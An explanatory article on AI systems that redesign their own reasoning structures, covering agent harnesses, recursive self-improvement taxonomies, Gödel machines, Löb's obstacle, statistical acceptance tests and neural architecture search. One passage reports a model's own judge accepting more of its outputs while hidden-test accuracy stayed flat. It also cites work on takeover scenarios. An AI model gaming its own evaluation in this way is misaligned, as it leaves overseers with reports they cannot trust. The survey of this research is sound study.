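# Whether AI Systems Can Construct Their Own Reasoning Architectures

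## What a reasoning architecture is and what it means to build one's own

A reasoning architecture is the lasting structure that determines how a system gets from a problem to an answer. In today's AI systems, part of that structure is in a neural network and part is in the ordinary code around it, and people designed most of both. Researchers have given some of the design work to automated search since the 2010s and to AI models since about 2023. A system might design the structure it reasons with, and perhaps even the procedure that improves that structure, or it might only ever produce answers inside a structure that people built.

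### The model and the code around it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To write, the system picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and runs the network again, often thousands of times. The network architecture is the arrangement of layers and connections, which engineers choose before training starts. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the network, of which there are often many billions. It does this first so that the model predicts text well and later so that it follows instructions and solves problems. Developers then usually freeze the weights. A frozen model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so anything it needs from earlier work has to be in the input text.

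*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on a language model as having two parts, the model and a piece of code called the harness. The harness writes the prompt, processes the answer, runs tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and keeps track of where the task stands. It repeats these steps until the task is done, without a person guiding each one.

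The same model, with identical weights, can perform very differently under different harnesses. Suppose a model fixes a certain kind of software bug on 20% of its attempts. A harness that makes one call and returns the result succeeds 20% of the time. Another harness makes ten calls, runs the program's tests on each attempt and returns one that passes. If the attempts are independent and the tests reliable, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. This is probably an overestimate, since attempts by one model tend to share mistakes. A harness that shows the model the error message and lets it revise can also fix bugs that ten attempts without feedback would all miss.

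Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) express this as a formula in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*. The answer is F(f_θ, x; c), where f_θ is the model with weights θ, x is the problem, and c is the budget, meaning how many samples, reasoning steps, rounds of checking or tool calls the system may use. The weights stay fixed while F and c vary.

*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes EmbodiedEvo, a system in which a coding agent practised each of a set of robot tasks on one scene and wrote down reusable skills and lessons. On new scenes, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded 30.17% of the time with those notes in its input, against 8.50% in the matched test without them. Two other models that read the same notes gained 8.86 and 5.50 percentage points. So part of the ability was in text outside any model's weights, but part evidently was not,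 since the notes helped the other models less. Some of the notes' content was surely knowledge of the tasks rather than a way of reasoning, and the totals don't separate the effects of the two.

### Where reasoning structure can sit

Reasoning structure can be found in five places, which differ mostly in how long a change lasts and how easily a machine can make one.

The network architecture is the deepest level. It limits what a single pass through the network can compute, and changing it substantially usually means training a new model. The weights hold the procedures the network learned. A model may have acquired a routine for long addition, or a habit of checking a result by a second method, without anyone programming either. Finding such a routine in the weights is itself a research problem.

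The shortest-lived reasoning architecture is a plan written for one problem. A model working on a proof may list the cases, choose an order and set aside a step for checking, then use that plan only for the rest of the attempt. The harness lasts longer because its prompts, tools, memory files and checks stay in force from one task to the next. It is also text and code that a language model can read and rewrite in minutes, which largely explains why so much recent work focuses on it.

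The last part is the improvement procedure, the steps that propose changes to a system, test them and keep some. In ordinary AI development, researchers carry out these steps by running experiments. In an automated system, a short program can ask a language model for a revised version, score it and keep whichever version scores higher. *Dalek* (2026) traces how the target of automated optimization has moved from prompts through structured context and workflows to harness code, and most recently to the optimizer's own code.

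Structure can also move from one part of a system to another. If an instruction to check the work helps, developers can train the model to check unprompted, which moves that structure from the harness into the weights. If a plan works once, an agent can save it to a memory file, which makes it part of the harness. The same behaviour may therefore come from different parts of two systems, and reading their output isn't enough to tell which part is responsible.

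### Reasoning about reasoning

"Higher-order" here means directed at the reasoning process itself, or at the procedure that changes it, rather than at the task. AI researchers have long studied the simplest form under the name metareasoning. For example, a chess program with two minutes left on its clock has to find a good move, but it also has to decide whether ten more seconds of search would improve the move enough to justify the time. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of such choices around 1990, treating each computation as an action whose expected benefit is weighed against the time it takes.

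Cognitive architectures are older still. Programs such as Soar and ACT-R fix the general machinery of a mind (its memories, its rule for choosing the next step and its way of learning) and leave the knowledge to be added. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed Soar in the 1980s. From early on, when Soar's rules could not settle which step to take next, it created a subgoal to make that choice, then stored the outcome as a new rule so that the same impasse would not come up again. Programs that reason about their own reasoning and keep the result have therefore existed for about forty years. But Soar could not change its impasse mechanism or its learning rule, which stayed as its designers had written them.

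The literature on recursive self-improvement is about systems that change their own machinery. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea from I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that could design better machines, to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in the 2000s defined it as self-improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve as well as its performance on tasks. The strictest theoretical version is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite helps.

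### Five tests

Writers use "self-improving" for systems that have little in common, from a chatbot that corrects a paragraph to a hypothetical laboratory without staff. Five questions separate them:

1. Does the change alter the process, or only an answer?
2. Does the system keep the change?
3. Does the change alter the system itself, or another system?
4. Who chose the options, the goal and the test?
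5. Does the change reach the procedure that makes changes?

An agent can change how it reasons without keeping the change, as when it draws up an unusual plan for one proof. It can also keep something without reasoning any differently, as when it stores yesterday's answers. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes a correction that affects only the current task from a persistent change to weights, prompts, memory, tools or harness code, which affects later tasks. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) draws the same line between local improvement and persistent adaptation. Neither work treats persistence as proof of benefit, and an agent can store bad lessons as easily as good ones.

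Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ on whether a system has to change itself. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes an AI that designs and creates a better AI, which creates a better one in turn. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) moves further from the idea of one program editing its own source code. It allows the loop to run through AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together, provided that each cycle's improvements add to the capacity for the next.

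Whether a system has improved itself depends on what counts as part of the system. Bai and colleagues had a strong language model write control code for a simulated robot, run it, read the record of what went wrong and write the next version. The control code improved, but the model's weights, prompts, tools and method of diagnosis stayed fixed. As they put it, "The recursion is over the artifact, not over the author." A good deal of work described as self-improvement can be very useful but likewise improves something the system produces rather than the system that does the improving.

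The question of who chose has three parts, and people can hand over one and keep the others. *RSI-Env* (2026), an environment for testing self-improving agents, varies them across three settings. In the first, the agent gets a named benchmark and feedback from it. In the second, it is told only which broad capability to improve, and must define a concrete problem and find its own evidence of progress. In the third and most open setting, it also picks the direction. All three settings keep an independent final evaluation.

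There is good reason to keep an external check. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while their accuracy on a hidden test did not change. Some researchers nonetheless argue that real self-improvement requires intrinsic metacognition, meaning that the system itself assesses and redirects its learning, rather than a loop that people wrote.

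The last question is whether a change reaches the procedure that makes changes. A system may be free to edit its improvement procedure without ever making it better. Chen and colleagues propose a swap test to check for improvement. The earlier and later procedures work on identical copies of one starting system, each with the same fixed budget, and the test compares the results on held-out tasks, which neither procedure has seen. A higher final score from one long run can't replace this test, because a fixed procedure also produces better systems if it runs for long enough.

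Few studies run this comparison. In a search closed in October 2026, Chen and colleagues found 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed a better improvement procedure and 23 of those reported some related comparison, but only 4 compared an earlier and a later procedure from identical starting points at a matched budget. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) similarly concludes, without giving a count, that few works update the procedure and fewer show that the update helps.

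### Four hard cases

| Case | Alters the process? | Keeps the change? | Itself or another system? | Who chose? | Reaches the improvement procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model writes a long chain of thought | Yes, for one problem | No | Itself, for one attempt | The model produces the steps; people set goal and test | No |
| A search picks a network from a menu | Yes | Yes | Another system | People chose options, goal and test | No |
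| An agent edits its own harness | Usually | Yes | Its harness, not its weights | The agent writes the options; people usually set goal and test | Only if the editable code includes the code that proposes and tests edits |
| A model learned to backtrack in training | Yes | Yes, in the weights | Itself, through a training algorithm | People set goal and test; the options come from the model's own attempts | No |

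A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the text steers the reasoning, and a long chain may contain a plan that no person wrote. Somebody could fairly call that construction, but Niu and colleagues class such methods as test-time scaling, which uses extra computation on a problem and typically leaves no lasting change after the answer. Dynamic Cheatsheet has the model distil problem-solving strategies after each task into a sheet that it reads before the next one. The weights are still frozen, but the system now keeps part of how it reasons, which makes the case for calling it construction stronger.

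It is doubtful whether a menu search counts as design, because engineers choose the options and the measure used to score them, and the search program is no better at searching afterwards. A large menu can still produce surprising results. If engineers allow five operations at each of twenty positions in a network, there are 5²⁰ possible networks, about 95 trillion, and the winner may be one that no engineer would have drawn. The case is harder to judge when the menu is everything one can write in a programming language, because the results are then limited almost entirely by what the search can find rather than by what people listed.

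An agent that edits its own harness comes closest to the ordinary meaning of building one's own architecture. How far it can go depends on which files it may edit. If it may edit only the code that governs how it solves tasks, the process for changing the harness stays fixed. If it may also edit the code that proposes edits and decides which to keep, a change can affect how later changes are made. Even then, the frozen model still does the thinking, and no edit to the harness alters it.

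Backtracking is the habit of noticing a dead end and returning to an earlier step. Developers can produce it without ever describing it, by rewarding a model for correct final answers over many thousands of practice problems. This makes a lasting change to how the model reasons, but the model didn't design the change either, at least not in the sense in which an agent writes new harness code. It produced attempts, and a training algorithm strengthened whatever preceded the successes. Structure can evidently arise without any designer, so the fact that nobody wrote a procedure down doesn't mean the system constructed it.

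### Stages and levels

Niu and colleagues rank systems by how much of itself each one can rewrite through its own improvement loop. They divide them by whether a change that a system keeps alters how it makes its next improvement.

The progression starts with fixed loops, designed by people, that improve some artifact. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve generate programs, score them and keep the good ones, and ADAS widens the search from solutions to the design of agents. The survey counts these as precursors of recursive self-improvement, because the rules for proposing, selecting and evaluating changes stay largely as people wrote them. The next stage is agents that modify themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own agent code and tests each new version, and the changed agents it keeps take part in the next round. Many such systems still generate and evaluate changes by a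 fixed procedure.

In its deepest form, the loop can also improve the agent that makes the modifications, as in Hyperagents. This makes progress hard to measure, because the agent with the best score today may not be the one whose descendants do best.

In September 2026, Yi Duan, Ying Liu and colleagues from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions released *The Last AI Built by Humans: Toward Genuine Recursive Self-Improvement*, which sets out a different ordering with five levels and drew press attention that autumn. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, AI at the lowest level only carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed. At the next level it chooses how to upgrade itself. At higher levels it works out what new information or experience it needs, and it adapts to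 changes after deployment. At the top it persistently refines the methods that improve AI. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* explains that people still lead most of the development at the lower levels. Bai and colleagues apply the scale to their own robot loop and credit it with the first three levels, which they describe as carrying out improvements, choosing a strategy and acquiring experience. Adaptation after deployment is therefore probably the fourth. They do not claim that their loop reaches the fifth.

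The two orderings agree on the highest level but rank the levels below it by different criteria. Niu and colleagues look at which parts the loop can rewrite, whereas Duan and colleagues look at which decisions people have handed over. A system that repeatedly rewrote its own improvement procedure against a benchmark that people chose could rank high on Niu and colleagues' ordering while deciding very little. *Evolutionary Safety* argues more generally that the dimensions of self-improvement need not rise together.

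Neither ordering grades the evidence, but *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) offers a four-level scale that does. L0 is adaptation within one task. L1 requires the system to retain a gain that helps in later, independent attempts. L2 requires that the system's own revisions to its improvement process persist and govern later updates. L3 requires that the revised process produce larger gains than the old one from the same starting points, with matched resources and independent tests. A loop that runs without human involvement could still be at L0 if it kept nothing it learned after the task.

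## What theory shows about programs that redesign themselves

The Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite helps. Nobody has built one in full, but it is still the best place to start because many later proposals keep its outline and replace the proof with something that takes less computation.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite even the code that decides on rewrites. Over a number of time steps, the program takes in data, produces outputs and receives rewards. Its utility function, u, is the expected total reward from the present step to the end of its life. The designers can choose any reward they can write as a formula, such as 1/t for a theorem prover that settles a conjecture after t steps.

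The machine runs two subroutines from the start. One is an ordinary problem solver, possibly a poor one, that interacts with the outside world. The other searches for proofs about how the machine would perform if its code changed.

Such proofs need axioms, which the designers supply. Some describe how each hardware instruction changes the memory from one step to the next. Others give the memory's initial contents (including the machine's own program), the rewards and costs of events, the utility function, and the designers' assumptions about the environment. The remaining axioms are those of ordinary arithmetic and probability theory. A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, much as some short programs print their own source code.

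A rewrite then happens as follows:

1. The searcher runs many small programs called proof techniques. Each writes a proof line by line, and the available instructions make it impossible to add an invalid line.
2. A proof technique also writes a candidate piece of code, the switchprog, which would rewrite the machine.
3. The machine checks whether the last line of the proof is an inequality of one particular form, which compares switching with not switching at a time t₁ slightly in the future.
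4. If it is, and t₁ has not passed, the machine hands control to the switchprog, which may overwrite all of the software, proof searcher included.

The inequality is

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit = 0), Env(t₁)].

Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of the environment, and switchbit is a single bit that triggers the rewrite. The symbol ⊕ means the same state, but with the bit set to the given value.

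The right-hand side of the inequality, the utility of not switching, already includes the value of every rewrite the machine might find by waiting, because a machine that does not switch goes on searching. So a machine that proves the inequality has proved that taking this rewrite now is better than waiting for another. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, provided that the axioms are consistent. But the machine may still be slow and bad at its job afterwards, and the guarantee holds only relative to the axioms and the utility function it started with.

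The same rule applies to changing the utility function. The machine can adopt a new one only if it proves that doing so scores better under the old one, so it can't simply assign itself huge rewards. It may also delete its own proof searcher if the environment gives the most reward for repeating one simple action as fast as possible.

### Why nobody has built a full one

Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine, which makes only the rewrites it can prove useful, must therefore ignore some that would help. Schmidhuber doesn't regard this as a serious loss, since people can't prove those rewrites useful either. But engineers often adopt changes without proof, and many of those changes work.

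Search time is a more practical problem. The initial searcher gives each proof technique a share of the running time that shrinks exponentially with the technique's length. If the language has 64 instructions and the right technique is 50 instructions long, its share is 64⁻⁵⁰, and finding it could take about 10⁹⁰ times as long as running it. Schmidhuber proves that his searcher is as fast as possible up to a constant factor, which in this example could be about 10⁹⁰. A Gödel machine could in principle reduce this factor by rewriting its searcher, but it would first have to use the slow searcher to find a proof that justifies the rewrite.

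The axioms are probably the greatest difficulty. Wu, Yin and colleagues argue in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) that probability axioms can handle uncertainty, but that it is hard to obtain a suitable model and proof for changes to a complex learning system. Nobody knows how to write axioms that would make it possible to prove that a new training rule will make a network with billions of weights better at programming. Bill Hibbard also argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that proofs about the outside world depend on assumed prior probabilities.

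### The regress of designers

The Gödel machine offers a clear answer to an old objection. Suppose people write a meta-agent, an agent whose job is to redesign a task agent. The task agent can now improve, but the meta-agent stays as people wrote it. They could add a meta-meta-agent to redesign the meta-agent, but however many levels they add, the top one is always a fixed human design, and its flaws limit everything beneath it. Unlike the Gödel machine, earlier general problem solvers by Leonid Levin and Marcus Hutter had an unchangeable outer algorithm of this kind, with slowdown factors that Schmidhuber puts at far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

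Schmidhuber avoids the regress by using a single level that can reason about itself. Since the utility function u covers the rest of the machine's life, a proof that a rewrite raises u already accounts for the rewrite's effect on all later rewrites, so no meta-meta-level is needed. The regress ends at initial axioms and a utility function that people chose, and every replacement must be better by the standard in force at the time. The drawback is that each proof has to cover the machine's whole future, including what it will do because of proofs it hasn't found yet.

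### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Suppose an agent A acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action serves its goal. A wants to build a successor B that follows the same rule with the same system. A can't check each of B's future actions in advance, because if it could, there would be little point in building B. But A knows that B will act only on a proof in T. To approve B, A must therefore infer "this action is good" from "T proves that this action is good", for actions it has never seen.

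Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a proof system T can prove the sentence "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when T can already prove φ. As Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu put it in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), a proof system can't trust itself except when it already knows the answer. If T trusted all its own proofs, it could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it could then prove 0 = 1.

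In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty a self-modifying agent has in trusting unseen proofs by a successor that uses the same axioms. Many rewrites avoid it, such as a faster routine for the same calculation, because they require no such trust. But it hinders the most important successors, which will reason their way to decisions their predecessor couldn't foresee. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, which a consistent machine can't prove about its own axioms.

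One approach is to let each agent build a successor that uses a slightly weaker system, which the stronger one can prove sound. The agents' logic weakens with each generation, and the process ends when there are no weaker systems left in the sequence. Another approach changes the logic of belief so that Löb's theorem no longer follows. The agents in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) have consistent beliefs, but they can escape the obstacle only by giving up some insight into their own knowledge, so they do not always know whether they know something.

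Mathematics can achieve a limited form of self-trust. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can prove that any given finite set of its own axioms is consistent, and any single proof uses only finitely many axioms. ZFC can also prove that it can do this for every such set. But if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that all of its axioms together are consistent. Christiano, Neyman and Xu also raise the possibility of a reasoner that weighs heuristic arguments and trusts itself in a looser sense, but they leave open how it would work.

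Critics object that programmers routinely prove facts about programs even though the general problem is undecidable, so the obstacle may seldom matter in practice. Defenders reply that a system that rewrites itself a billion times, with a one-in-a-billion chance of a disastrous mistake each time, has about a 63% chance of making at least one, and that ordinary testing can't provide even that much confidence in each change. This reply seems right for a system that will rewrite itself a billion times with no outside check. It is much weaker for current agents, which make a few dozen changes under a fixed test.

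### Testing in place of proof

Schmidhuber relied on testing before he turned to proof. In the 1990s he and his colleagues used a "success-story algorithm" that undid self-modifications unless they were followed by a lasting rise in the rate of reward. Recent systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine likewise test each new version on tasks without proving anything about it.

Tests are noisy, so a useless change sometimes scores well by luck. Suppose a system tries 100 useless changes and adopts each one that passes a test with a 5% false-positive rate. On average it adopts five, and it has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of adopting at least one. Now suppose 10 of the 100 changes help and the test detects 80% of those. The system then adopts on average 8 good changes and 4.5 useless ones, so more than a third of the changes it adopts do nothing.

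Wu and colleagues fix in advance δ, the largest acceptable probability of ever adopting a change that doesn't improve the expected score. The k-th confirmation test gets an error rate α_k, and the rates must add up to no more than δ. One valid choice is α_k = δ/[k(k + 1)]. With δ at 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the hundredth about 0.0005%.

The system may propose any changes and screen them on development data. Before drawing fresh data for a confirmation test, it must freeze the candidate, the current version and the scoring rule, and set aside α_k from its error budget. It adopts the candidate if the evidence meets the threshold set by α_k, which is used up even if the candidate fails. Wu and colleagues prove that the chance of even one bad adoption over the whole run is then at most δ, even though later proposals depend on earlier results. This guarantee is weaker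 than a Gödel machine's because it covers only the expected score on one declared test, not the machine's future as a whole, and a system that rejects every change also satisfies it.

Their experiments show that the guarantee requires more evaluations and can worsen final results. In one, a program adjusted a numerical method over 40 rounds, and the researchers ran 2,000 such trajectories. When the program adopted whatever looked better on eight test problems, 76.5% of trajectories took on at least one change that didn't help. With the error budget, none did, and the program solved 77.7% of problems at the end instead of 75.8%, but this took about nine times as many evaluations. A plain 5% test on fresh data also made no errors and needed fewer evaluations than the budget. In a set of synthetic trials, between 3% and 4% of trajectories had errors under the plain test, compared with about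 0.2% under the budget. But nearly all the errors the budget prevented were changes with no effect, and the final results were worse because it also rejected useful changes.

Small gains take many test cases to confirm. For one simple test that Wu and colleagues analyse, a sample of (2/μ²)(√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))² is enough, where μ is the true gain, α is the acceptable chance of a false acceptance, and β is the acceptable chance of missing the gain. For a gain of one percentage point and β = 20%, this is roughly 200,000 test cases on the first attempt and 450,000 on the hundredth. Better tests need fewer, but the number still climbs steeply as the gains shrink. Wu and colleagues also prove that if each attempt can gather only a limited amount of evidence, in a sense they make precise, the expected number of acceptances over an unlimited run is finite.

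Statistical testing also requires the evaluator, the test data and the record of the budget to be in a protected layer that candidate changes can't modify. Changing that layer needs a separate argument, which brings back the regress. Statistical testing avoids Löb's obstacle partly because the system can't rewrite all of itself.

### What a test can and cannot approve

An average score can rise while an agent gets worse at things it used to do well. To prevent this, *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions. A change to the harness must bring a large enough gain on tasks the agent has been failing, and it must not shift performance much on tasks the agent has been getting right. Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks, and an average shift of 0.05 is allowed on the other 60%. If the whole shift is a loss, the overall score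 falls by 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. The gain on failed tasks must therefore add more than 0.03 to the overall score, plus a margin for measurement error.

This rule can't approve any changes once an agent's failure rate is low enough. If the agent earns 1 for each success and 0 for each failure, and the combined measurement error is 0.02, that happens when it fails fewer than about 6.7% of its tasks. Better versions may still exist, but the possible gains are too small to cover the assumed losses. Cai and colleagues show that a second rule, which uses evidence about each candidate's actual losses, can still approve changes beyond this point. So some apparent plateaus in self-improvement may come from the test rather than the agent.

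Sengupta (2026) notes in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* that gates around a frozen model can only select among behaviours the model already produces. On 52 software-repair tasks, Sengupta's additions raised one model's score from 24 to 28 and another's from 29 to 34, but the choice of base model mattered more.

Learning theory can guarantee that a system which does well on enough examples will do well on new ones, but only if its capacity, roughly its ability to fit arbitrary data, is bounded. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proves that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if a single bound limits the capacity of everything it could turn itself into. Without such a bound, a series of changes that each look sensible can leave the agent unable to learn tasks it could have learned before. The proposed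 remedy is to accept a change only if it passes the usual test for improvement and keeps capacity under a cap.

### When improvement compounds

None of this settles whether one improvement leads to the next. Yudkowsky wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that nobody had formally modelled smarter agents producing still smarter ones, but several groups have done so since.

The simplest case is a geometric series. Suppose a first gain of size 1 makes possible a gain of size r, which makes possible one of size r², and so on. If r is below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − r), which is 2 for r = 0.5 and 10 for r = 0.9. If r is 1, every round adds as much as the last, and if r is above 1, each round adds more. It is hard to tell these cases apart from the early rounds. After three rounds, the total is 2.71 for r = 0.9 and 3.31 for r = 1.1, although the first total never reaches 10 and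 the second grows without limit.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds a fuller version for the whole process of AI research, including the people involved. Recursive gain, a, is how much a rise in AI research ability would raise the productivity of later AI development. Only a fraction χ of that gain survives evaluation, integration and training. Frontier hardness, σ, is how much harder each advance makes the next one. The ratio R = χa/σ corresponds to r. If an advance could raise later productivity by 6%, but half of that gain is lost and the advance makes further progress 4% harder, then R = 3/4 and the effect dies away.

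In the basic model, more chips or researchers speed up progress, but they scale the feedback and the difficulty equally and so leave the ratio R unchanged. Fast progress therefore isn't evidence of a self-amplifying loop. Delay doesn't change the threshold either, but it limits how fast progress can grow above the threshold. If an improvement takes time τ to come back as a better research system, the extra progress can't grow at a rate above (ln R)/τ. With R = 2 and a delay of six months, it doubles every six months at best, whatever the budget.

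Unlike r, R changes as research advances. Burtsev assumes that a given research paradigm has a limit and that progress gets harder as it approaches, which eventually pulls R below 1. He marks two points on the way, at 50% and 80% of the distance from today to the limit, and labels them artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI). With a delay of half a year and different values of a, the model gives:

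| Recursive gain a | Highest R reached | Years to AGI mark | Years to ASI mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.11 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.29 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Even feedback far too weak to amplify itself moves the second date 22 years earlier. The specific years mean little, because Burtsev set the 24-year baseline from expert surveys and chose the other values to show different regimes. The differences between rows are more informative, because they show that the result depends almost entirely on a, which nobody has measured.

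The loop can also run through several organisations. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and each gets another 0.4 from the other's advances through publications, shared tools or staff who move between them. The pair has an R of 1.1, so together they amplify improvements that neither could amplify alone.

### What theory leaves to experiment

No theorem supplies the two quantities that matter most. The first is how often a system generates a change worth keeping. Cai and colleagues show that if one generated change in a thousand is worth keeping, a batch of 100 independent attempts will include one less than 10% of the time, however good the test is. They also construct a case in which a successful first update leaves the agent with no chance of generating another.

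The second is the strength of the feedback. In a note on a related economic model, two researchers at METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, say the most uncertain link is the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and they list data that AI developers could release to narrow the range.

Experiments on single agents have a smaller version of the same problem. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between coding agents' benchmark results and their potential for further self-improvement. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put an agent that their system had discovered in charge of making the improvements. They couldn't tell whether it did this better than the human-designed agent, because the results were noisy and repeat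 runs were expensive.

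## Automated search for neural network designs

Network architecture was the first kind of reasoning structure that researchers used automated search to design. About ten years of experiments give some idea of how often such a search finds a change worth keeping. Early programs chose from options that people had listed, while recent ones use language models that can write a new design as code.

### Classical architecture search

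In neural architecture search, a program proposes network designs, tests them and uses the results to propose more. Thomas Elsken, Jan Hendrik Metzen and Frank Hutter divided such programs into three parts in a 2019 survey. The search space is the set of designs the program can reach. The search strategy determines which of them it tries next. The performance estimate is a rough measure of a design's quality that doesn't require training it in full. It can come, for example, from training a smaller version for a short time.

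Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, then at Google, published the study that made the field popular in 2016. Their controller, a small recurrent neural network, generated each design as a sequence of choices. For every layer of an image classifier, it picked a filter height and a filter width from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. With 64 options per layer, there are about 10²⁷ possible 15-layer networks, not counting optional connections that skip layers.

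Another program then built the network, trained it on CIFAR-10 (a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes) and measured its accuracy on photographs kept out of training. Zoph and Le used that accuracy as a reward. Nobody can differentiate through the whole business of building and training a network, so they borrowed a method from reinforcement learning, which estimates the direction in which to change the controller's weights θ as

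(1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇θ log P(aₜ | aₜ₋₁, …, a₁; θ) (Rₖ − b).

Here m is the number of designs in a batch, aₜ is the t-th choice in a design, Rₖ is the reward for design k, and b is a running average of recent rewards. Every choice in a design becomes more likely next time if the design's reward is above b, and less likely if it is below. The method doesn't separate the effects of individual choices, which is one reason it needs so many trials. The search trained 12,800 networks, using 800 GPUs (processors used to train neural networks) at a time. Its best network had an error rate of 3.65%, about the same as the best human designs of the time.

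Most of that computing went into networks that the search then threw away. DARTS, which Hanxiao Liu, Karen Simonyan and Yiming Yang introduced in 2018, instead trains one large network that contains all the options at once. At each position it applies every candidate operation o from a set O and blends the results:

ō(x) = Σₒ [exp(αₒ) / Σₒ′ exp(αₒ′)] o(x).

Each α is a number that training can adjust, so the program chooses between operations by gradually turning some up and others down. At the end, it keeps the strongest operations and trains the resulting network from scratch. The search took a few days on a single GPU, and the network it found had an error rate of 2.76%.

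Liu, Simonyan and Yang also drew a small batch of designs at random from the same space, and the best of them had an error rate of 3.29%. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar ran random search with the same shortcut, a single set of weights shared by all candidates, and its error rate averaged 2.85%. The elaborate search strategy therefore beat random search with shared weights by about a tenth of a percentage point.

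Random search works well when good designs are common. If 5% of the designs in a space are about as good as the best one, 60 random draws will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Good designs were common in this search space because the people who built it chose operations that already worked, arranged them in a pattern borrowed from successful networks, and supplied a training recipe that suited the result. They probably deserve most of the credit for the designs.

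One response is to make the search space much larger. Esteban Real and colleagues did this in 2020 with AutoML-Zero, which assembled learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. It rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent, which is impressive from that starting point, but the search used enormous amounts of computing to reach ideas that were already decades old.

### ASI-Arch and the meaning of "state of the art"

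Language models offer another approach because they are trained on the research literature and can write any layer that a programmer could. Several groups have tried this on linear attention, a family of neural network designs.

Nearly all current language models use a network architecture called the Transformer. Its attention step compares each new word fragment with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention replaces the growing record of earlier fragments with a memory matrix S of fixed size. Each fragment t yields three lists of numbers: a key kₜ (where to store), a value vₜ (what to store) and a query qₜ (what to look up). The simplest version is

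Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ, with output oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ.

If the same key comes up again with a new value, this memory returns the sum of the old value and the new one. DeltaNet fixes this by storing only the error in what the memory would have predicted, an update that Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2021 and that Songlin Yang and colleagues found a way to train in parallel in 2024:

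Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)ᵀ.

When the key has length 1, looking it up straight afterwards returns exactly vₜ.

In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a system called ASI-Arch to try to improve on DeltaNet. One agent reads about earlier attempts, proposes a new layer and writes its code. A second trains and debugs the network, and a third analyses the result for the next round. The agents use OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. The proposing agent starts from one of the ten best designs so far, sees four of the next forty, and can draw on about 150 notes the researchers distilled from about 100 papers on linear attention.

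Each design gets a score:

Fitness = ⅓[σ(Δ_loss) + σ(Δ_benchmark) + LLM_judge].

The first two terms measure improvement over DeltaNet in text prediction and on benchmarks. The function σ flattens large gains so that no single number dominates. The last term is a language model's rating of the design's complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty. As the measured gains flattened out, this rating counted for more, and Xu and colleagues note that it kept rising to the end of the run. That isn't much evidence of progress, since the search was selecting for high ratings.

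The search ran 1,773 experiments on networks of 20 million weights. Of these designs, 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the filters. The researchers enlarged about 150 designs to 340 million weights. At that size, 105 qualified as "state of the art", which presumably means that each beat the human designs in the group's own test. The researchers then trained five designs at 1.3 billion weights. The whole project used about 20,000 GPU hours.

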